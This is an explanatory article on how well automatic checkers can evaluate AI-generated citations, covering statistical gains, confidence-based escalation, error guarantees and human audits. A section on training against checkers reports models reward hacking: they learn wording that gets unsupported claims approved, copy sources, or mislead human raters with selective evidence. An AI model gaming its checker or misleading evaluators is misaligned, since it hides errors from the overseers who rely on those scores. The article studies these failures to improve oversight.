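False alarms cause the decline. When 99% of citations hold, 1,000 citations include ten bad ones. The checker flags nine of these along with 99 good ones, so a flagged citation is still probably good. The gain falls further if the generator's errors also become harder to catch. If 95% of citations hold and the checker approves 40% of the bad ones instead of 10%, 400 human labels combined with the checker's output would be only as informative as about 449 human labels alone.

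Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on two real benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of expert preferences between chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the gain slightly, but it still stayed below 2 for the strongest models.

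### Choosing which citations people label

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, but a checker's scores can also help choose which citations they label. One simple method is to sort all the citations into ten groups by score, have people label some from each group in proportion to its size, and average their labels. This prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring citations by chance.

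In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this method on three sets of human preferences and on 19 systems from *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), a task in which a system returns an answer with a supporting text. After they sorted by score, adding the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the average squared error by only a further 1.00–5.27%. Sorting and correcting mostly use the same information, so doing one leaves little to gain from the other. They also found that more precise estimates for each system didn't necessarily make it easier to pick the best system.

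*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) achieved a larger saving by combining the two methods and collecting extra labels where the checker was least certain. In a test of whether summaries were fully attributable to their source documents, 300 human ratings with the checker gave about as much certainty as 600 without it. Accepting a small bias can also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, which lowered squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when cases were also sorted by the judge's confidence. These savings are worthwhile, but people still have to label hundreds of cases.

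Some evaluations test whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a checker's error rates from human labels and converts the limit into a maximum share of cases that the checker may flag. With a limit of 5% and the 90%-accurate checker, that share is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. To allow for uncertainty in the error rates, the paper's formula lowers the maximum share to about 11.5% when there are 400 labels, 20 of them for bad citations. This corresponds to a true failure rate of about 1.9%. With the 400 human labels alone, a failure rate of about 3.2% would be low enough to pass. Using the checker therefore makes it harder for a good system to pass in this case, but the paper also derives the conditions under which a checker helps.

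### Averages and single errors

A weak checker can still find individual errors despite these limits. If the same checker reviews 1,000 citations, 50 of them bad, it flags 45 of the bad ones and 95 good ones. A person who reviews these 140 flags will find the 45 bad citations, while someone picking citations at random would have to read about 900 to find as many. The checker therefore cuts the work of finding bad citations by more than 80%, even though it adds only a third to the value of human labels for estimating the average.

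The difference comes from false alarms. They add noise to an estimate of the average, and only more human labels can reduce that noise. When the aim is to find errors, a reviewer only has to check each false alarm once.

This saving depends on the checker catching 90% of this generator's bad citations, which it won't do if the two models share many errors. If it caught only 17%, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B rejected Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, it would flag eight or nine bad citations along with the 95 good ones. A random selection of the same size would contain about five bad ones. Reviewing the flags would be only slightly better than reading at random, and the checker would approve about 41 of the 50 bad citations.

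## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy its checker

In the studies so far, nobody trained the generator to score well with the checker that judged it. But developers also use checkers to choose between drafts and to reward answers during training, and both practices favor whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. A generator can also raise its score without fooling the checker, for example by writing less or copying its sources.

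### A 91% accurate checker as a reward

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, each with one cited claim, and the citation supports the claim in 200 of them. A checker approves 95% of the supported drafts and 10% of the unsupported ones. It judges 910 drafts correctly, so it would do well in most validation tests. The developers then train the generator on the checker's approvals, and the generator learns wording that makes the checker approve 40% of unsupported drafts.

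| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported drafts approved | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Unsupported drafts approved | 80 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Share of all drafts approved | 27% | 51% |
| Share of approved drafts that are unsupported | 30% | 63% |

The approval rate nearly doubles, although the generator supports no more of its claims than before. The checker now judges only 67% of drafts correctly, but someone who trusted the original validation would mistake the higher approval rate for progress.

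A system can learn to get unsupported claims past its checker without intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a certain kind of wording gets unsupported claims approved slightly more often, training makes that wording more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

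Training may also improve the drafts. If it raised the share of supported drafts from 20% to 50%, the unsupported share of approved drafts would return to about 30%, even with the higher false-acceptance rate. Training against a checker therefore helps only if the improvement in drafts more than offsets the rise in false acceptances.

Choosing the best of several drafts also depends on the checker, even without training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only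 0.27, and GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly worked much better. A support checker could similarly be good at identifying which questions produce bad citations but poor at picking the best-supported answer to a given question.

### Training on support scores

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues at Google (2023) trained a model that writes one-sentence news summaries, rewarding it when an entailment classifier judged that the article supported its summary. The classifier's approval rate rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. On a sample of 100 articles, human raters judged 27.3% of the original model's summaries fully supported, compared with 56.6% of the trained model's. They also rated the trained model's summaries as more concise and better at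 covering the main point.

The training helped, but it left errors that the classifier couldn't detect. If the human sample is typical, and the classifier approved every summary that people accepted, it approved about half of the unsupported summaries before training and 88% afterwards. Many of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article, and the classifier had accepted most of these. The summaries also became shorter. Among 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, 27 had lost a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. After training, the smallest model tested wrote summaries about half as long as the reference summaries.

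Developers now use support scores to train research assistants too. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward that scores full, partial and no support on the same scale as TREC. The reward also depends on whether the cited text is relevant and whether uncited claims need a citation, but 40% of it depends only on whether the citations point to text the system has stored.

The clearest evidence of what can go wrong comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding*, by Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026). They trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of five or more matching the passages exactly, and "expected answers" measures how many of the known short answers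 appear.

| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

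The checker wasn't necessarily wrong here, because a copied sentence usually does have support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that have support, then

reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the model's own sentences have support, raising the copied share from 30% to 70% lifts the reward from 92.4% to 95.6% without making the model's own sentences more reliable. Copying can be useful when readers want quotations, but this model also stopped giving much of the information people asked for. The two penalties reduced copying compared with the plain reward, but led to more refusals and more sentences that said little beyond the question.

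### Rewards for detail and relevance

If a support reward encourages short answers, one remedy is to reward detail as well. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested adding a detail reward to one based on the share of claims that web search results supported. They also tried a relevance reward, which a model gave when it preferred the new answer to one from the original model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

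| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail reward improved both measures of factuality but made the answers worse, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practiced immigration law and then gave many correct facts about that field. The relevance reward largely fixed this, although the last column measures something close to what that reward trained for. Different models judged the answers in training and in the final test, but no people checked the results,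 which the researchers attributed to cost.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a similar problem with another model. A reward based on the share of supported claims cut the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They did better with an all-or-nothing reward, which the model earned only if a verifier found nothing in its answer that contradicted the retrieved documents. Incorrect claims fell to 37.5% and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). However, when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, this reward also produced short, uninformative answers.

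This all-or-nothing reward wouldn't be enough for citations, because a passage can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The report of the heart drug trial doesn't contradict the claim that deaths fell by 30% in patients over 65, so the claim would earn the full reward.

Pham and colleagues instead changed which sentences earn credit. Their method rewards a sentence only if the model wrote most of it itself, the passages support it, and the checker would not have accepted it from the question alone. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, a judge not used in training found 38% fewer errors among the models' own sentences, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

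Human raters also found an improvement, but a smaller one. On one set of questions, they judged 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the original's. For the same model and questions, the automatic judge found a fall from 27.9% to 17.4%, counting only sentences the model wrote itself. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, people preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The method also made models less likely to decline questions that the passages didn't answer.

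### A stronger checker

The choice of checker matters as well as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a checker to decide whether each answer met a list of criteria. Before training, two checkers were compared with a panel of three leading models on the criteria for the medical questions. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of them, and GPT-OSS 120B on 92%.

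At regular points in training, the researchers examined the criteria the checker had newly begun to approve. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new approvals at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS 120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Part of the rise with GPT-4o mini could have occurred because real improvements were running out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of new approvals. But GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, and in the second half of training the trained model lost a quarter of its gains on a separate medical benchmark.

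Both checkers wrongly approved answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or only matched the criterion's topic. A checker that accepts partial matches would also tend to approve the heart drug claim, which its passage only partly supports.

The stronger checker reduced false acceptances but couldn't make up for what the criteria left out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria and the original model's when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less correct, relevant and concise. A support checker has a similar limit, because even a perfect one would not detect that an answer ignores the question.

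### What averaging several evaluators removes

Another approach is to reward the average score from several evaluators, so that wording that fools only one of them earns little. As with voting panels, averaging reduces the errors peculiar to one evaluator but not the ones they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when a generator searches for answers that score well. In a simple version of their model, each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error c that all evaluators share and an error u that is peculiar to that evaluator. With J evaluators, the error in the average has variance

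v = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

For example, if a single evaluator's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is shared, v is 0.44 with five evaluators and can't fall below 0.3.

If the generator writes K drafts and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score will tend to be too high, because the search favors drafts with lucky errors. Under the paper's assumptions, and leaving aside any constant bias, the expected overstatement is at most

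√(2v × ln K)

Measured in standard deviations of a single evaluator's error, this limit with 32 drafts is 2.63 for one evaluator, 1.75 for five and 1.44 for an unlimited number. It grows slowly with the number of drafts, doubling from 10 drafts to 10,000.

Disagreement between the evaluators doesn't reveal the shared error either. Suppose they all overrate answers that apply an overall result to a subgroup. Their scores would be the same if those answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these two situations, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

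They also had five real evaluators score a small model's answers to 120 mathematics questions, with 32 answers per question. About 37% of the questions had at least one right answer, but the answer with the highest average score was right on only 10%. Single evaluators did about three percentage points worse on average, and no more complex way of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The small model rarely solved these problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

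The mathematical limits also don't cover a generator that keeps changing as it trains. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes such an experiment on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising. The generator had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

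### Held-out checkers and fresh human labels

Developers can watch for reward hacking by scoring the generator with a second checker that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family for this. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the divergence, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally. A bias against a particular style could still explain it if training makes that style more common. If both judges share a weakness, both scores may rise while the answers get worse. The second checker also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of the generator.

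Fresh human labels can reveal errors that all the checkers share. In the example of 1,000 drafts, if people labeled 100 approved drafts before training and another 100 afterwards, they would find about 30 unsupported the first time and about 63 the second. A change that large would be obvious, but smaller changes take many more labels to detect. If the unsupported share of approved drafts rose from 1% to 3%, people would have to label roughly 800 drafts each time to have a good chance of detecting it.

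The labels can also help retrain the checker. Roit and colleagues describe earlier work on summaries in which researchers kept collecting human feedback on the current model's output and using it to update the reward model. This addresses new kinds of error as they appear, but it requires human judgment throughout training.

### Whether training can fool people too

Defenders of automatic checkers can reply that training may also exploit human weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then asked people to evaluate the answers within a few minutes. People approved more answers after training, though the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages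 and 18 on programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

However, the training had serious flaws. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward models for the reading questions never saw the story, and the generator usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. When the critics gave the reward models and the generator the full story and switched to a newer generator that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. They repeated only one of the three experiments, without the human tests. They still accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

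A reward model that never sees the story is like a support checker that never reads the cited passage, so the original training is weak evidence about checkers that do read it. But the flaws in training don't change the finding that people who had the passage and three minutes to decide accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. Those passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Raters who compare one claim with a short passage have an easier job, but a claim that rests on several long documents could mislead them similarly.

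## Whether low confidence reveals the checker's mistakes

Training a generator against a checker favors errors that the checker accepts, and the checker may accept them with high confidence. People who review only the uncertain cases will miss those high-confidence errors. The DeepMind experiment showed that reviewing low-confidence cases helps find mistakes but can leave more than half of them unreviewed.

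### Counting the errors that nobody reviews

The error counts below come from a calculation based on the accuracy figures that Jain and colleagues published.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower, sent to people | 280 | about 111 | 39.5% |
| Above 0.62, kept | 1,638 | about 125 | 7.6% |
| All | 1,918 | about 236 | 12.3% |

People saw only the 14.6% of sentences that the AI was unsure about, and these contained 47% of the errors. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 14.6% of the errors, so the confidence score was informative. But the other 53% of the errors were in sentences the AI was confident about. Those sentences had a lower error rate, but there were nearly six times as many of them.

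Better calibration wouldn't have removed the errors above the threshold. Jain and colleagues describe their scores as fairly well calibrated, and even well-calibrated scores allow some errors at high confidence. To leave few errors above the threshold, a checker has to give low confidence to most of its wrong verdicts and high confidence to most of its right ones.

Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, another name for the AUC in the SciFact comparison. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict, so 0.5 means confidence is no help in finding errors. Below 0.5, reviewing the least confident cases tends to find fewer errors than reviewing at random.

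### Where the number comes from

A checker's confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its one-word verdict, a number the model states when asked, or the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict, as in the DeepMind experiment. These measures can disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

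Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a method called simulated annotators. They give the model five examples of one person's past judgments and ask it to judge a new case, then repeat this with examples from four other people. Confidence is the average probability that the five runs give to the winning verdict, so it falls when the simulated people disagree. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results at predicting which of two texts most people preferred. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct verdicts.

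| Source of confidence | Chat answers: calibration error | Chat answers: AUROC | Summaries: calibration error | Summaries: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 21.7% | 0.642 | 19.6% | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 21.5% | 0.550 | 19.4% | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5% | 0.723 | 3.9% | 0.755 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors here. Jung and colleagues also tried sampling several reasoned answers and measuring how much they varied, which took more computation and did about as well as the first two methods. Simulated annotators did best. Most of their improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people, because calibration error on the chat answers was still only 11.3% when the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones.

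Repeated sampling can miss many mistakes on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who had OpenAI models answer each science question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those high-agreement cases the answer was wrong. A smaller version was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. These models had no source to consult and answered without extended reasoning, so a support checker should do better. The DeepMind rater, which searched the web before each verdict, was wrong on only 7.6% of the sentences above its threshold.

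### Calibration in support checking

The most direct evidence on support checking comes from *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026). Ten leading models judged 2,700 texts against their sources and stated their confidence. The texts included summaries, answers written from retrieved documents and claims by search systems. With an ordinary prompt, the models' calibration errors ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. When Hsiao told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before deciding, every model's calibration error fell, to between 3.3% and 13.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning about overconfidence.

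A warning can improve calibration without helping to find errors. If it lowers every confidence score by ten points, the scores may match accuracy better, but the same verdicts will still have the lowest scores. Newer models weren't consistently better calibrated. With the improved prompt, GPT-4o's calibration error was 4.1% and GPT-5.4's was 9.1%, although GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate.

Word probabilities are becoming harder to use because companies are withdrawing access to them. Hsiao reports that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude and that Google stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even when available, they may not reveal a checker's mistakes. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge gives its verdict in a structured format. In three Qwen3.5 models, errors tended to have higher probabilities than correct verdicts, with AUROCs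 between 0.32 and 0.49.

Qi and colleagues instead drew confidence from the judge's written checks. The confidence depends on whether the individual checks agree with the final verdict, how clearly the claims pass or fail, and whether the reasoning rests on the evidence. This raised AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen models, and reached 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1 mini. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) similarly found that the share of an answer's claims that passed an outside check was better calibrated than the generator's own stated confidence, with a calibration error of 9.3% compared with 13.9%.

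Checkers built on small models may be especially poor at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rephrasing the request moved the confidence for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, though the answers themselves hadn't changed. A threshold chosen with one prompt therefore needs retesting when the prompt changes.

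### Why a checker can be confidently wrong

All these measures depend on the model's output showing some uncertainty. If the training data repeated a false claim many times and rarely contradicted it, the model may have learned no competing answer. It will then give the false answer a high probability and repeat it in every run. A generator trained on the same data may make the same claim, and the checker would be no more likely than the generator to show uncertainty about it.

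*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* gives examples of wrong answers, including a false account of where ambulances originated. The researchers compared each answer with three further samples from the same model. The samples varied in wording but often repeated the same misconception. All three supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

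A support checker can misread a passage with high confidence, even when it has the passage as input. Suppose a trial report defines "older patients" as those over 55, in a section that the checker doesn't receive. The cited passage says that deaths fell by 30% among "older patients", and the answer applies this to patients over 65. The checker may rate the claim as supported with high confidence, because the usual meaning of "older patients" fits the claim.

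*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that depended on a definition the checker hadn't been given. Disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence both had AUROCs of about 0.62 for finding DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors. For common words that a text had redefined, the AUROCs fell to 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence. The decision model Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, did about as poorly, with 0.64 on contracts. Once Jev had the definition, its confidence identified errors well. Giving a checker more of the source can therefore make its confidence more useful, but low confidence won't reliably show when the checker needs more.

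Different models can also share their most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three language models on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident, and those are the verdicts an escalation scheme keeps. However, where several people had rated a case, they had usually disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Shared training data is one possible cause of the overlap. For example, Perplexity used an OpenAI model to label some of the training data for Decider, a second decision model.

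Disagreement between checkers can expose some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between models flagged confident mistakes that repeated sampling missed.

### The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*

Even an imperfect confidence score can have a threshold with a known error limit. Jung and colleagues set theirs using a few hundred human-labeled cases. They start with a threshold so strict that the judge decides only its most confident cases, and count how often it disagrees with the human labels. They then lower the threshold in steps, recounting each time.

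The observed disagreement rate could be low by luck, so the procedure calculates an upper limit for the true rate. Suppose the target is at least 90% agreement, and the method is allowed to fail for one calibration set in ten. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge decides 100 cases and gets 4 wrong, which gives an upper limit of about 7.8%. At 0.90, it decides 200 and gets 12 wrong, for a limit of about 8.8%. At 0.85, it decides 250 and gets 20 wrong, an observed rate of 8%. The upper limit is then about 10.7%, which exceeds the 10% disagreement allowed, so the procedure stops and uses 0.90.

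The guarantee applies only to the cases the judge decides, and coverage is the share of all cases it decides. On a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and had two cheaper models judge first, passing a case to GPT-4 only if both were unsure. Together, the three models decided 63.2% of the cases on average and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the guaranteed 90%. When the researchers instead accepted GPT-4's judgment wherever its confidence was at least 0.85, it decided 95.2% of the cases but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

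In a batch of 1,000 such comparisons, the models would decide 632 and leave 368 undecided. Up to about 95 of the 632 verdicts could differ from the human label and the target would still be met. People would also find many of the undecided cases hard, since human raters agreed with one another less on the cases the models left undecided.

When most citations are good, a checker can meet an agreement target by approving everything, so a guarantee of agreement doesn't ensure that it catches bad citations. The threshold would have to limit how often the checker approves bad citations.

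The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to another group. The models still met the target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. However, both groups came from the same collection, and a new chatbot might differ more. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another.

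### Escalating to a stronger model

Uncertain cases can also go to a better model instead of a person. In September 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. Jev's verdict was final if its confidence was at least 0.9. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, 31.5% went to GPT-6 Astra, and these contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

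Jev's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes on these pairs than the AI's confidence was in the DeepMind experiment, but Jev also escalated a larger share of the cases. On ordinary comparisons, it escalated 25% of the pairs, which included 82% of its errors. On a harder set, mostly about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it escalated 65% of the pairs, which included 90% of its errors. Correcting those errors then depended on GPT-6 judging the escalated pairs correctly. Of the 75 pairs in the harder set that Jev got wrong when judging alone, GPT-6 also got 15 wrong.

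The task in the study most similar to support checking was judging 3,000 short answers against supplied evidence. At the same threshold, Jev kept 2,491 verdicts, of which 171 were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. Its overall accuracy implies about 381 errors in total, so roughly 45% of its errors would have gone unreviewed. The true share could be quite different, because many of the labels were faulty. When a person re-examined the disputed answers in a sample of 240, only 10 of Jev's 30 apparent errors turned out to be real.

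Persuasive writing made Jev's confidence less reliable. Its high-confidence verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer in a pair was more elaborate, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. If a generator learns to write more impressively, escalation could therefore miss more errors, even if the generator makes no more of them than before.

The models did worst when they checked 200 general answers for made-up content without any source. Jev was right on 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, all close to chance, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so no threshold could have separated its errors from its correct verdicts. A person watching only the models' confidence would have had no reason to step in. The same models were right about 69–70% of the time when they checked summaries against their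 source documents. The two sets had different texts and labels, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

### A guarantee for unsupported citations

Goo and colleagues designed a rule that limits unsupported citations that a checker accepts, the errors that matter most here. The rule uses the checker's score for how likely the passage is to support the claim, so a low score means the support looks weak.

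The first step is to collect n citations that people have labeled unsupported, have the checker score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the rule may miss a share a of bad citations, the threshold is the score at rank

(n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

The rule flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 labeled citations and a = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

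This works because a new unsupported citation from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ordered by score. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, where the rule flags it. The guarantee holds even if the checker is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated, but a poor checker has to flag more good citations.

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of labeled citations. The threshold from any particular set of 99 would usually catch between about 83% and 95%. With fewer than nine labeled citations, the rank would be higher than n, and the rule could guarantee 90% only by flagging everything.

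The guarantee fails if the new bad citations are harder to spot than the labeled ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using passages from the right paper that didn't contain the answer, which were easy to reject and had an average score of 0.20. They then applied it to scientific claims paired with passages that were on topic but contradicted them. These scored 0.50 on average, and a threshold set to catch 90% of the easy bad citations caught only 37% of them. Setting it to catch 98% of the easy ones raised this to only 61%. Goo and colleagues consider these claims close to the hardest case and expect real citation errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

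Resetting the threshold on the harder examples restored the 90% catch rate, but the new threshold flagged about 46% of the citations. The original had flagged about 3% of the citations from one research assistant and 6% from another. If 50 of 1,000 citations were bad and the new threshold caught 45 of them, about 415 of its 460 flags would be false alarms.

Goo and colleagues advise labeling about 200 flagged citations to reset the threshold, but these may not be enough to set it correctly. Every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so a new threshold based only on those can't be higher than the old one and can't flag the bad citations that scored above it. People would need to label a random sample that includes approved citations. If 5% of citations are bad, they would have to read about 2,000 citations to find 99 bad ones.

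### Random audits of confident approvals

The simplest way to find out what a checker misses is to review a random sample of its confident approvals. If 1% of these approvals are wrong, people have to check 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance of finding none is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If they find none, the error rate is probably below 1%. For an error rate of one in 1,000, they would have to check 2,995.

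Errors as common as those in the DeepMind experiment are much easier to detect. With 7.6% of the confident verdicts wrong, a random sample of 38 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding one shows that the checker makes confident errors, but not which other verdicts are wrong. People can look for more errors of the same kind, such as results applied to the wrong patient group, but they would have to read half of the cases to find half of all the errors by random sampling.

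The audit gives valid estimates even if every checker makes the same mistake. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in a simulation where all the checkers failed together on about 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid because they relied on human checks of randomly selected cases. The checkers' quality affected only how many human labels were needed.

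The checker's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on uncertain and confident verdicts, weighted by each group's share of all verdicts. Suppose people find errors in 30% of the least confident tenth of verdicts and in 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of estimate on GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of exam questions, grouped by confidence. With 200 labels, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping the answers this way helped only a little. When they took the same number from every group, the typical error was 4.6 points, because they used too many labels on small groups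 that hardly affect the total. The method doesn't need calibrated confidence, because people measure the error rate in each group directly.

Auditors make mistakes too. A sample of 299 approvals with a 1% error rate contains about three bad citations. An auditor who wrongly rejects 5% of good citations would also report about 15 good ones as bad. A second careful reviewer would have to decide which reported errors are real before anyone could use the result.

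### How much people can review

The table compares how much work each rule would create per 10,000 verdicts if people reviewed every case it flagged. The hours assume one rating per case at 25.2 ratings an hour, the speed of the DeepMind raters. Those raters had to search the web, so comparing a claim with a short passage should be faster. The rules come from different tasks, so the table shows the range of workloads but not which rule is best.

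| Rule | Cases to review | Hours | Share of errors sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, threshold 0.62 | 1,460 | 58 | 47% |
| Jev at 0.9, answers with evidence | 1,700 | 67 | about 55% by the benchmark's labels |
| Jev at 0.9, ordinary comparisons | 2,480 | 98 | 82% |
| Jev at 0.9, difficult comparisons | 6,480 | 257 | 90% |
| Goo and colleagues, threshold reset on hard cases | 4,600 | 183 | 90% of hard bad citations |
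| Random audit | 299 | 12 | about 3% |

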